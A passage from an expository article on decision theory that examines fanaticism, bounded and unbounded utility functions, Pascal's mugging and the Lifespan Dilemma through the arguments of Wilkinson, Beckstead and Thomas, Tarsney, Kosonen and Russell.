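With u(n) = n/(n + k) and k set at ten billion lives, that person rejects the twentieth trade. By then the machine would save 10²² people if it worked and 981 if it failed. The trade would raise the first number to 10²³, but they reject it because of a 1% risk of saving 980 people instead of 981. This refusal is much harder to defend than declining to gamble with 100,000 years of your own life.

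Timidity has even stranger implications for harms. Let the utility of n days of misery be −n/(n + 10,000), which never falls below −1. Someone facing 30,000 years of certain misery would then trade it for a 99.9% chance of a longer period, however long, and a 0.1% chance of none. Timid views also make the right choice depend on events we can't affect, as in Wilkinson's Egyptology and Indology cases.

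**Recklessness.** A reckless person prefers the ticket that almost certainly doesn't work. They also face the difficulties with St. Petersburg gambles, even if they reject expected utility theory, because Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble better than each of its prizes without assuming that theory.

If a tiny chance of some finite life is better than a guaranteed century, the same tiny chance of living forever must be better too. A reckless person will therefore also give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure, and right, that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia or spend their resources searching for infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably choose the search, and they will continue for as long as any doubt remains.

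A reckless person might still behave normally today, since a flourishing civilisation may be the best means to either kind of good. But their reasons would be odd. Their main reason not to smoke might be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to give them infinite value, with lung cancer a minor consideration.

**Giving up transitivity** lets you say what most people feel, that each ticket is better than the one before and that the last is worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give it up, but they think it would be fair to become more confident in doing so after seeing the alternatives. However, giving it up doesn't tell you when to stop trading. If you accept every trade that improves your ticket, you still die that night. And if you would then pay to get your first ticket back, someone can lead you through the same trades again, as Yudkowsky's stranger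 does for two cents.

You could also stop at an arbitrary step. A commenter on *The Lifespan Dilemma* recommended this, arguing that the brain's motivations don't add up to a consistent whole. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a similar view in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas. He thinks that decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that we can sometimes depart from it without being irrational. This is sensible advice for someone offered the devil's trades. But a person who stops after 20 trades has still declined a vastly larger prize to avoid a 0.1% cut in its probability, so in that choice they are as timid as someone with bounded utility, only without giving a reason.

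### Wilkinson's argument from small tradeoffs

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. In a 2022 paper in *Ethics*, he argues that the alternatives are worse, and tries to show this without assuming that we should maximise expected value. His first argument is a version of the devil's sequence with two premises.

- Minimal Tradeoffs: there is some fixed fraction r, less than 1, such that for any chance p of any good v, there is a larger good for which a chance of r × p is better.
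- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A forum *Summary* of the paper sets r at 0.999999. We start with a guaranteed good. Minimal Tradeoffs implies that a 0.999999 chance of some larger good is better. Applying the premise again implies that a 0.999999² chance of an even larger good is better still. After about 23 million applications, the probability is below one in 10 billion. Transitivity then implies that this last gamble is better than the guaranteed good. The same argument works for any starting good and any probability above zero, so fanaticism follows.

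Minimal Tradeoffs excludes bounded utility before the sequence begins, though it seems modest because r can be as close to 1 as we like. The premise requires a single value of r to work for every good. If a person's utility is bounded and M is its lowest upper bound, then whichever r we choose, some good is worth more than rM, and no prize makes up for multiplying that good's probability by r.

The argument depends on the rate r being fixed. If r can vary with the good, someone with bounded utility can accept this weaker premise, because a large enough prize will always persuade them to take at least a small reduction in probability. But the sequence no longer leads to fanaticism. Suppose the utility of n happy days is u(n) = n/(n + 10,000), and a person is certain of 10,000 happy days. Their expected utility starts at 0.5, and every trade they accept raises it. Since no prize has a utility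 of 1, the reductions they accept must shrink quickly enough to keep their chance of winning above 50%, however many trades they make.

We could replace Minimal Tradeoffs with two other premises. The first is that for every certain good, a 99% chance of some larger good is better. The second is that if we prefer one option to another, we still prefer it when both become only 99% likely. Together with transitivity, these premises also lead to fanaticism, and they take only about 2,300 rounds to reach odds of one in 10 billion. Someone with bounded utility accepts the second premise, which is a case of the independence axiom, but must reject the first, because it fails for any good worth more than 0.99 × M.

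Dismissing Wilkinson's argument for this reason alone would be unfair, because the premises of any valid argument rule out the denial of its conclusion. It should be judged by whether people who haven't taken sides find Minimal Tradeoffs plausible. They probably do when the good is a long life or the rescue of a thousand people, but when it is already 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lives, they can only extrapolate from such cases.

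Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are no better. He cites findings that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings are good reasons to distrust our reaction to the devil's last ticket, but also our enthusiasm for the individual trades, since people who treat a 1% risk like no risk will hardly notice a 0.1% cut in probability.

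### A sequence for the other side

Opponents of fanaticism also have a problem with sequences. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) distinguishes people who merely deny that rationality requires fanatical preferences from anti-fanatics, who think rationality requires the opposite preferences. Anti-fanatics hold that a rational person will sometimes choose a sure good over a small enough chance of a better one, no matter how much better.

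Tarsney points out that real choices are rarely between a certainty and a long shot. Voting, for example, slightly changes your candidate's already substantial chance of winning, rather than raising it from zero to one in a million. In one case, suppose you can have either a sure gain of 1 or a two-in-a-million chance of a million. In another, you already have a 49.9999% chance of a million, and can either add 1 to whatever you get or raise that chance to 50.0001%. Someone who thinks it fanatical to give up the sure gain in the first case should think the same about the second, because the sure gain and the difference in probability are the same in both.

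But nobody can apply this attitude consistently. Tarsney proves that a general version of anti-fanaticism conflicts with three principles: preferences don't run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle holds, and for any outcome, a better and a worse one are possible. As a simplified example, suppose you would always give up 0.1 percentage points of your chance of a longer life, however long, for one extra happy day. If you start with a million happy days for certain and accept this trade 1,000 times, you end up with 1,000 happy days and no chance of the million, which is certainly worse than what you started with.

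Someone with bounded utility avoids this trap, but only by making some choices that look fanatical. Let u(n) = n/(|n| + 10,000), where negative numbers stand for days of misery, and suppose you face an even chance of 10²⁰ happy days or 10²⁰ miserable ones. Adding 1,000 happy days whichever outcome occurs would raise your expected utility by about 10⁻³³, because the utilities of both outcomes are so close to the bounds. Moving 10⁻³⁰ of probability from misery to happiness would raise it by 2 × 10⁻³⁰, or about 2,000 times as much. So you would give up those 1,000 days, almost three years of happiness, for a change in probability far smaller than one in a trillion.

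Tarsney advises people who dislike fanaticism to leave some of their preferences incomplete, so that in these cases they prefer neither option. His argument can also support a weak form of fanaticism, but only with the more contentious premises that preferences are complete and transitive. Incomplete preferences don't commit you to paying the mugger, but they also give you no reason to refuse him, and few people who refuse feel that paying would have been just as reasonable.

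### Does the implication refute unbounded utility?

An expected utility maximiser avoids fanaticism if and only if their utility has a ceiling. The objection that unbounded utility implies fanaticism is therefore correct, but by itself it only restates what the two sides disagree about. It gives Wilkinson, who accepts fanaticism, no reason to change position.

The Lifespan Dilemma shows more, because the disagreement is within a single person. Yudkowsky wants to make each of the stranger's trades but finds the gamble they lead to very hard to accept. He admitted that the dilemma confused him, and that the harder he pressed himself for answers, the odder they became. He can't resolve it by saying that his utility function isn't up for grabs, because he also prefers the original gamble to the last one, and no utility function can represent that preference together with all his others. One reader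 suspected that Yudkowsky had learned how badly people neglect large numbers and had gone to the opposite extreme, when the truth might lie somewhere between.

For a person in this position, the sequence is evidence against unbounded utility, and its strength depends on the prize. If the prize is more years of your own life, a bound means stopping the trades at something like a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, and many people would be content with that. If the prize is other people's lives, a bound means leaving 9 × 10²² people unsaved because of a 1% risk to one person. Someone could reasonably find fanaticism more repugnant in the first case and timidity more repugnant in the second.

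Being unsure which view is right doesn't lead to a compromise, at least if we treat uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty. Suppose you give 99.9% of the weight to a bounded function and 0.1% to an unbounded one. Your overall utility is then

0.999 × n/(n + 10,000) + 0.001 × n,

which has no ceiling, so you accept all the devil's trades. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any positive weight on a reckless theory has this effect if you and each theory you take seriously maximise expected utility, and if you follow the theories whenever none of them disagrees. They allow that we could take this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty in this way. An alternative is to act on whichever theory you find most probable. Someone who did that and leaned towards the bounded function would stop after five trades, even if they thought there was a 49% chance that they should have continued.

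## Test cases against bounded utility

Someone who settles on a bounded utility function still has to decide where the limit lies. Take u(n) = n/(n + k) again, but let n be the number of lives a choice saves and let k be 10¹⁰. Saving one life for certain then has a utility of about 10⁻¹⁰. Saving vastly more than 10¹⁰ lives has a utility just under 1, so a chance p of doing so has an expected utility of about p. A person with this function will therefore let someone die for that chance whenever p is greater than about one in 10 billion.

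### How high to set the bound

At much better odds, the bound makes little difference. Suppose a mugger offers a one-in-a-billion chance of saving N people in exchange for one life. Someone who values every life equally accepts if N is over 1 billion, while someone with the bounded utility function accepts if N is over about 1.1 billion.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that this person doesn't flatly refuse at longer odds either. At the odds in Bostrom's dialogue, one in 10 quadrillion, they would give up as much as a millionth of a life. If a life is worth two million times as much to them as $5, a millionth of a life is worth $10, so they will pay a mugger who asks for $5. Kosonen adds that they won't lose all their money, though they might if the mugger keeps coming back.

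To keep the $5 at those odds, they need k to be below 5 billion. Saving all eight billion people alive is then less than four times as good as saving one billion. If they put the mugger's odds at one in two trillion, k has to be below a million, and they would rather save 10 million people for certain than take a 90% chance of saving everybody. A bound as high as 10⁵⁰ lives hardly affects ordinary choices, but it stops only the most absurd muggings, and a bound low enough to stop less absurd ones also makes real lives count for less.

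A commenter in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the discussion of Christiano's proof, defended utilities that are large but bounded, arguing that if enormous value is achievable, staying sane, keeping your options open and finding out what is going on is a reasonable bet for achieving it. This reply depends on the bound. If spending $5 elsewhere raises the chance of a nearly perfect outcome by more than the mugger's odds of delivering, that is the better use of the money whatever he promises. With unbounded utility, he could make up for his lower odds by promising more. Someone with bounded utility may still spend the $5 on a long shot, but on a more sensible one than paying the mugger.

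A bound also affects choices that involve no small probabilities. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, one coin toss gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and one hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If the utility of n days is n/(|n| + 10,000), with n negative for misery, the extra happy years raise the utility of heads by less than three billionths, while the second hour of misery lowers the utility of tails by about four millionths. Someone with this utility function therefore chooses the first toss, giving up an even chance of nearly 10⁸⁰ more happy years to avoid an even chance of one more hour of misery. In Kosonen's version for harms, an even chance of one extra lollipop can make up for an even chance of a huge number of extra unhappy lives.

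One forum commenter worried that an AI with bounded utility might calculate that it had reached 99.999% of what was achievable and decide that expanding further or living longer wasn't worth it. An AI with a utility function like n/(n + k) would still take any improvement that had no downside. But at that point it would refuse even a one-in-50,000 risk of losing everything, however much it stood to gain.

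### Why ancient Egypt matters

So far n has counted only the lives that a choice affects. But if the bound is on how good the world as a whole can be, n must also include the lives that exist whatever the person chooses. Suppose there are already 10¹² good lives, and k is 10¹⁰ as before. One more life now raises utility by about 10⁻¹⁴, and the best possible prize raises it from 0.9901 to just under 1, or by about 0.0099. Dividing the first gain by the second gives a threshold of about 10⁻¹², a hundredth of the earlier threshold. In general, if b good lives already exist, the person will give up one life for a vast prize at any odds better than about 1 in (b + k).

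This is background dependence, where goods that the choice cannot affect change which option is better. Suppose that the 100 billion or so people who have lived so far all had good lives. The threshold is then one in 110 billion. If Egyptologists discovered that ancient Egypt had 200 million more good lives than we thought, the threshold would fall to one in 110.2 billion. Someone offered odds of one in 110.1 billion should refuse before the discovery and accept afterwards. The objection comes from population ethics, where Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit discussed a similar problem for the view that we should maximise average welfare.

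The discovery about Egypt has a tiny effect on the threshold here, and the effect is even smaller if the bound is higher. With k at 10²⁰, the threshold would change by only two parts in a trillion. But a higher bound also lets more muggings succeed.

Beckstead and Thomas find it deeply implausible that greatly improving the lives of about a billion people in extreme poverty could have only trivial value because wonderful things had happened in other galaxies. But a fall in the value of each life doesn't by itself change any choice. If everything else we could do is also worth 10,000 times less, we should still help the poor. The difficulty arises when events elsewhere reduce the value of some gains more than others.

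They construct a case of this kind, which works against any timid theory. In a version with smaller numbers, people in a distant galaxy may receive some great benefit, and we can't influence whether they do. We must choose between A and B.

| | 10% chance | 0.01% chance | 89.99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who benefit far away in any case | 10¹⁴ | 0 | 0 |
| Extra people who benefit if we choose A | 10¹⁷ | 0 | 0 |
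| Extra people who benefit if we choose B | 0 | 10¹⁴ | 0 |

A offers a thousand times the chance of helping a thousand times as many people. But with k at 10¹⁰, A's expected utility is just under 0.1, while B's is 0.1001 × 0.9999, or about 0.10009. The person chooses B, because A helps only if the distant people have already brought the world close to its limit. Without those people, A would be about 1,000 times as good as B.

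In another of their cases, a person with bounded utility bets on a conspiracy theory. The citizens of a utopia have records of a long and happy past, but their historians can't rule out that an earlier generation forged them. Suppose the records describe 10¹⁵ good lives, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are fake and the past was worth nothing on balance. One policy would add a billion good lives if the records are genuine. Another would add a million if they are fake. With k at 10¹⁰, the first policy adds about 10⁻¹¹ to expected utility and the second adds 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten times as much. People often adopt a bound to keep improbable stories from controlling their decisions, but here the bound lets such a story decide which policy is better.

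### A function that ignores Egypt

Some functions with an upper bound avoid the Egyptian problem. Let u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k), the curve that Alaoui and Penta derived for people who dislike risk as such. If b good lives already exist, n more of them raise utility by

e^(−b/k) × (1 − e^(−n/k)).

The existing lives multiply the value of every gain by the same factor, so they can't change which option is better. With k at 10¹⁰, the threshold for giving up one life stays at about one in 10 billion no matter how many Egyptians there were.

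This doesn't help when our options are beneficial only if the past was a certain way. In the utopia, the factor is e^(−100,000) if the records are genuine and 1 if they are fake. The citizens would therefore act on the conspiracy theory even if its probability had 43,000 zeros after the decimal point.

The function also has no lower bound. If negative numbers stand for miserable lives and a mugger threatens to create 10¹² of them, the utility of that outcome is 1 − e¹⁰⁰, or about −2.7 × 10⁴³. Even at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, the threat has an expected utility of about −2.7 × 10²⁷, whereas no amount of good can have a utility above 1. A mugger who threatens harm can therefore demand anything. He also needs a smaller threat than he would against someone with no bound at all. At those odds, he must threaten 10¹⁶ lives to make a person who values all lives equally give up one life, but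 only 138 billion to make a person with this utility function do so.

No other function that depends only on the total does better. Suppose that existing lives never affect a choice, so that each additional billion of them multiplies the value of every gain by some fixed factor. If the factor is less than 1, gains become less valuable as the world improves but more valuable without limit as it gets worse, so utility is unbounded below. If the factor is more than 1, utility is unbounded above. If it is exactly 1, utility is linear and so unbounded in both directions. Anyone who maximises expected utility and wants utility bounded on both sides must therefore let existing lives, including those lived in ancient Egypt, sometimes affect their choices.

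### Wilkinson's Indology argument

Wilkinson's Indology argument, named after the study of India's past, challenges anyone who gives up expected utility so as to refuse long shots and still ignore ancient Egypt. Suppose that, whatever happened in the past, you would rather save one life for certain than have a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many. Suppose also that you don't know how much good or bad ancient India contained. Its total value, measured in lives, is as likely to be positive as negative, and the chance that it is more than x from zero is e^(−x/10,000,000).

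Total value here is the value of ancient India plus the result of your choice. Saving one life raises the chance that this total is at least zero by about 1 in 20 million, because it makes a difference only if India's value is less than one life short of zero. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million lives raises it by about 1 in 3 million, because winning would make up for a shortfall of up to 10 million. The long shot is therefore about six times as effective as the safe option, and its advantage is at least that large at every other level of total value. This means the long shot stochastically dominates the safe option, or is more likely to reach any given level. Kosonen sets out the general proof that, with a suitable kind of uncertainty about the background, any long shot with a large enough prize dominates the safe option.

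It is very hard to deny that an option is better if it is more likely to reach every level of value. So while you know little about India, you should take the long shot. But you also know that if you studied Indian history and learned the true figure, you would save the one life, whatever the figure was. You must therefore act against a judgement you know you would make if you knew more, let facts about ancient India influence your choice, or accept fanaticism. Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the most plausible of these. Both his objections assume that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains (see *Summary*).

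Someone with bounded utility avoids the conflict by letting the total value in India affect their choice. For some totals, they would take the long shot after learning the truth. The argument therefore gives them no problem beyond the one about Egypt, but it makes that problem harder for other opponents of fanaticism to avoid.

### Russell's reply

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that the general principles behind these arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism. The argument from distant times and places relies on separability, the principle that what happens far away doesn't affect which of our options is better. An example that Kosonen takes from Russell shows that separability fails for the St. Petersburg gamble.

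Someone tosses a dime until it lands heads, which takes n tosses, and also tosses a penny once. A full game saves 2ⁿ lives. A reduced game saves either 1 life or 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 lives, depending on how the penny lands. We can play one game here and another in a distant galaxy.

| | Penny lands heads | Penny lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Two full games | 2ⁿ here, 2ⁿ far away | 2ⁿ here, 2ⁿ far away |
| Two reduced games | 1 here, 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 far away | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 here, 1 far away |

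On its own, a full game saves 2, 4, 8, … lives with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, …. A reduced game saves 1, 3, 7, … lives with the same probabilities, so it is worse. By separability, two full games must be better than two reduced ones. But both pairs save exactly 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives however the coins land, so they must be equally good.

The Indology argument relies on a reflection principle. If you know that you wouldn't prefer A to B whatever you learned, you shouldn't prefer A to B now. Fanatics violate this principle as well, which is why a fanatic might pay $50 not to be told what a St. Petersburg ticket had won.

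We could limit both principles to cases where they don't cause contradictions, and Russell finds that the limited versions support fanaticism when combined with stronger additional assumptions. But Kosonen argues that whatever justifies the limited separability principle should also justify the general one. If distant events are irrelevant, it is hard to see why they should become relevant when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. In the published paper, Russell calls the situation "unstable" and finds every consistent view very strange. Wilkinson still considers the Egyptology argument compelling.

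Russell's reply weakens the argument from general principles more than the argument from cases. Unlike someone whose utility is bounded on both sides, someone with the unbounded function u(n) = n can ignore Egypt in every choice with finitely many outcomes, which probably includes every choice anyone will ever face.

### Choosing what is worse for everyone

Kosonen found another problem with applying a bounded function to everyone's total welfare. People who do this will sometimes choose an option that is better for no one and worse for some, and in certain cases one that is worse for everyone.

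Suppose a planner can either give each of 100 people a welfare of 10 or toss a single coin that gives them all 30 on heads and 5 on tails. The coin toss gives each person an expected welfare of 17.5. People may reasonably be averse to risks to their own welfare, so let a welfare of w have a utility of w/(w + 10) for each person. The safe option is then worth 0.5 to each of them and the coin toss about 0.54, so the coin toss is still better for everyone.

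The planner applies the same function to total welfare, W/(W + 10). The safe option gives a total of 1,000, with a utility of about 0.9901. The coin toss gives a total of 3,000 or 500, with an expected utility of about 0.9885. The planner therefore chooses the safe option, although it is worse for all 100 people.

We can repair this case by using W/(W + 1,000), which makes the planner agree with them. Now suppose that only Alice can gamble on the coin toss. Whatever the planner does, the other 99 people will have a total welfare of 99,000 if the coin lands heads and zero if it lands tails. The extra 20 that Alice could gain on heads would raise the planner's utility by about 0.000002, while the 5 she could lose on tails would lower it by about 0.005. So the planner denies her a gamble that is good for her and affects no one else.

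Kosonen proves that no function bounded above and below avoids such cases. Consider a gamble with an even chance of raising or lowering Alice's welfare by some fixed amount. If a planner considered the gamble at least as good as leaving her alone at every level of total welfare, each successive increase of that amount would add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility would have no upper bound. If the planner never considered it better than leaving her alone, each successive decrease of that amount would subtract at least as much utility as the one before, so utility would have no lower bound. A planner whose utility has both bounds must therefore favour the gamble at some totals and oppose it at others, even though whether it is good for Alice doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is.

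The result fits a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a planner and all individuals maximise expected utility, and the planner never goes against what is better for some and worse for none, then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. With equal weights and no limit on the number of people, this sum has no bound.

This is a serious objection to bounded utility as a moral standard, at least for people who think total welfare is what matters. Kosonen notes that ignoring small probabilities leads to the same kind of violation, so the result doesn't favour that alternative. The objection is weaker against the claim that a particular person's utility is bounded, because people's preferences about strangers often don't match what is best for those strangers.

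### Being unsure whether utility is bounded

Harsanyi's theorem also applies to people who are unsure whether their utility should be bounded. Beckstead and Thomas treat the unsure person as the planner and the rival theories as the individuals, and conclude that any positive weight on a reckless theory makes the mixture of theories reckless. They also think it is hard to justify giving reckless theories zero credence, since many standard theories put no limit on value.

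One could reply that utilities from different functions have no common scale. When we gave a weight of 99.9% to n/(n + 10,000) and 0.1% to n, we treated one happy day on the unbounded function as equal to the whole range of the bounded one. Nothing in the standard theory justifies this, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. We could instead count 10³⁰ days as one unit of the unbounded function. That function would then add only 10⁻³¹ to the expected utility of accepting Bostrom's offer of 10¹⁸ days, and Pascal would keep his wallet.

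But the mugger could then promise 10⁶⁰ days, and Pascal would pay. Changing the unit only changes how much the mugger has to promise, so the reply needs the stronger claim that no scale is correct.

Beckstead and Thomas's proof derives the weights from the person's own preferences, so it doesn't assume a correct scale for comparing theories. Anyone who meets the proof's conditions chooses as if they had put the theories on a common scale, whether or not any fact supports that scale. The exceptions are cases in which theories cancel out exactly, such as when someone gives equal weight to total utilitarianism and its opposite.

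The lack of a common scale could instead be a reason to have no preference when the theories disagree. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their argument fails if this happens often enough. A small credence in unbounded utility would then not force Pascal to pay the mugger. But, as with the incomplete preferences that Tarsney recommends, he would have no reason to refuse either, even if he was 99.9% sure that his utility was bounded.

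Another approach is to set the scale separately for each decision, so that the difference between the best and worst available options counts as 1 on every theory. If Pascal can only pay or refuse, refusing then beats paying by 99.9% to 0.1%, whatever the mugger promises. But the scale depends on which options are available, so adding a third option that every theory ranks last could reverse the order of the other two. Pascal would therefore no longer be maximising the expectation of any single utility function.
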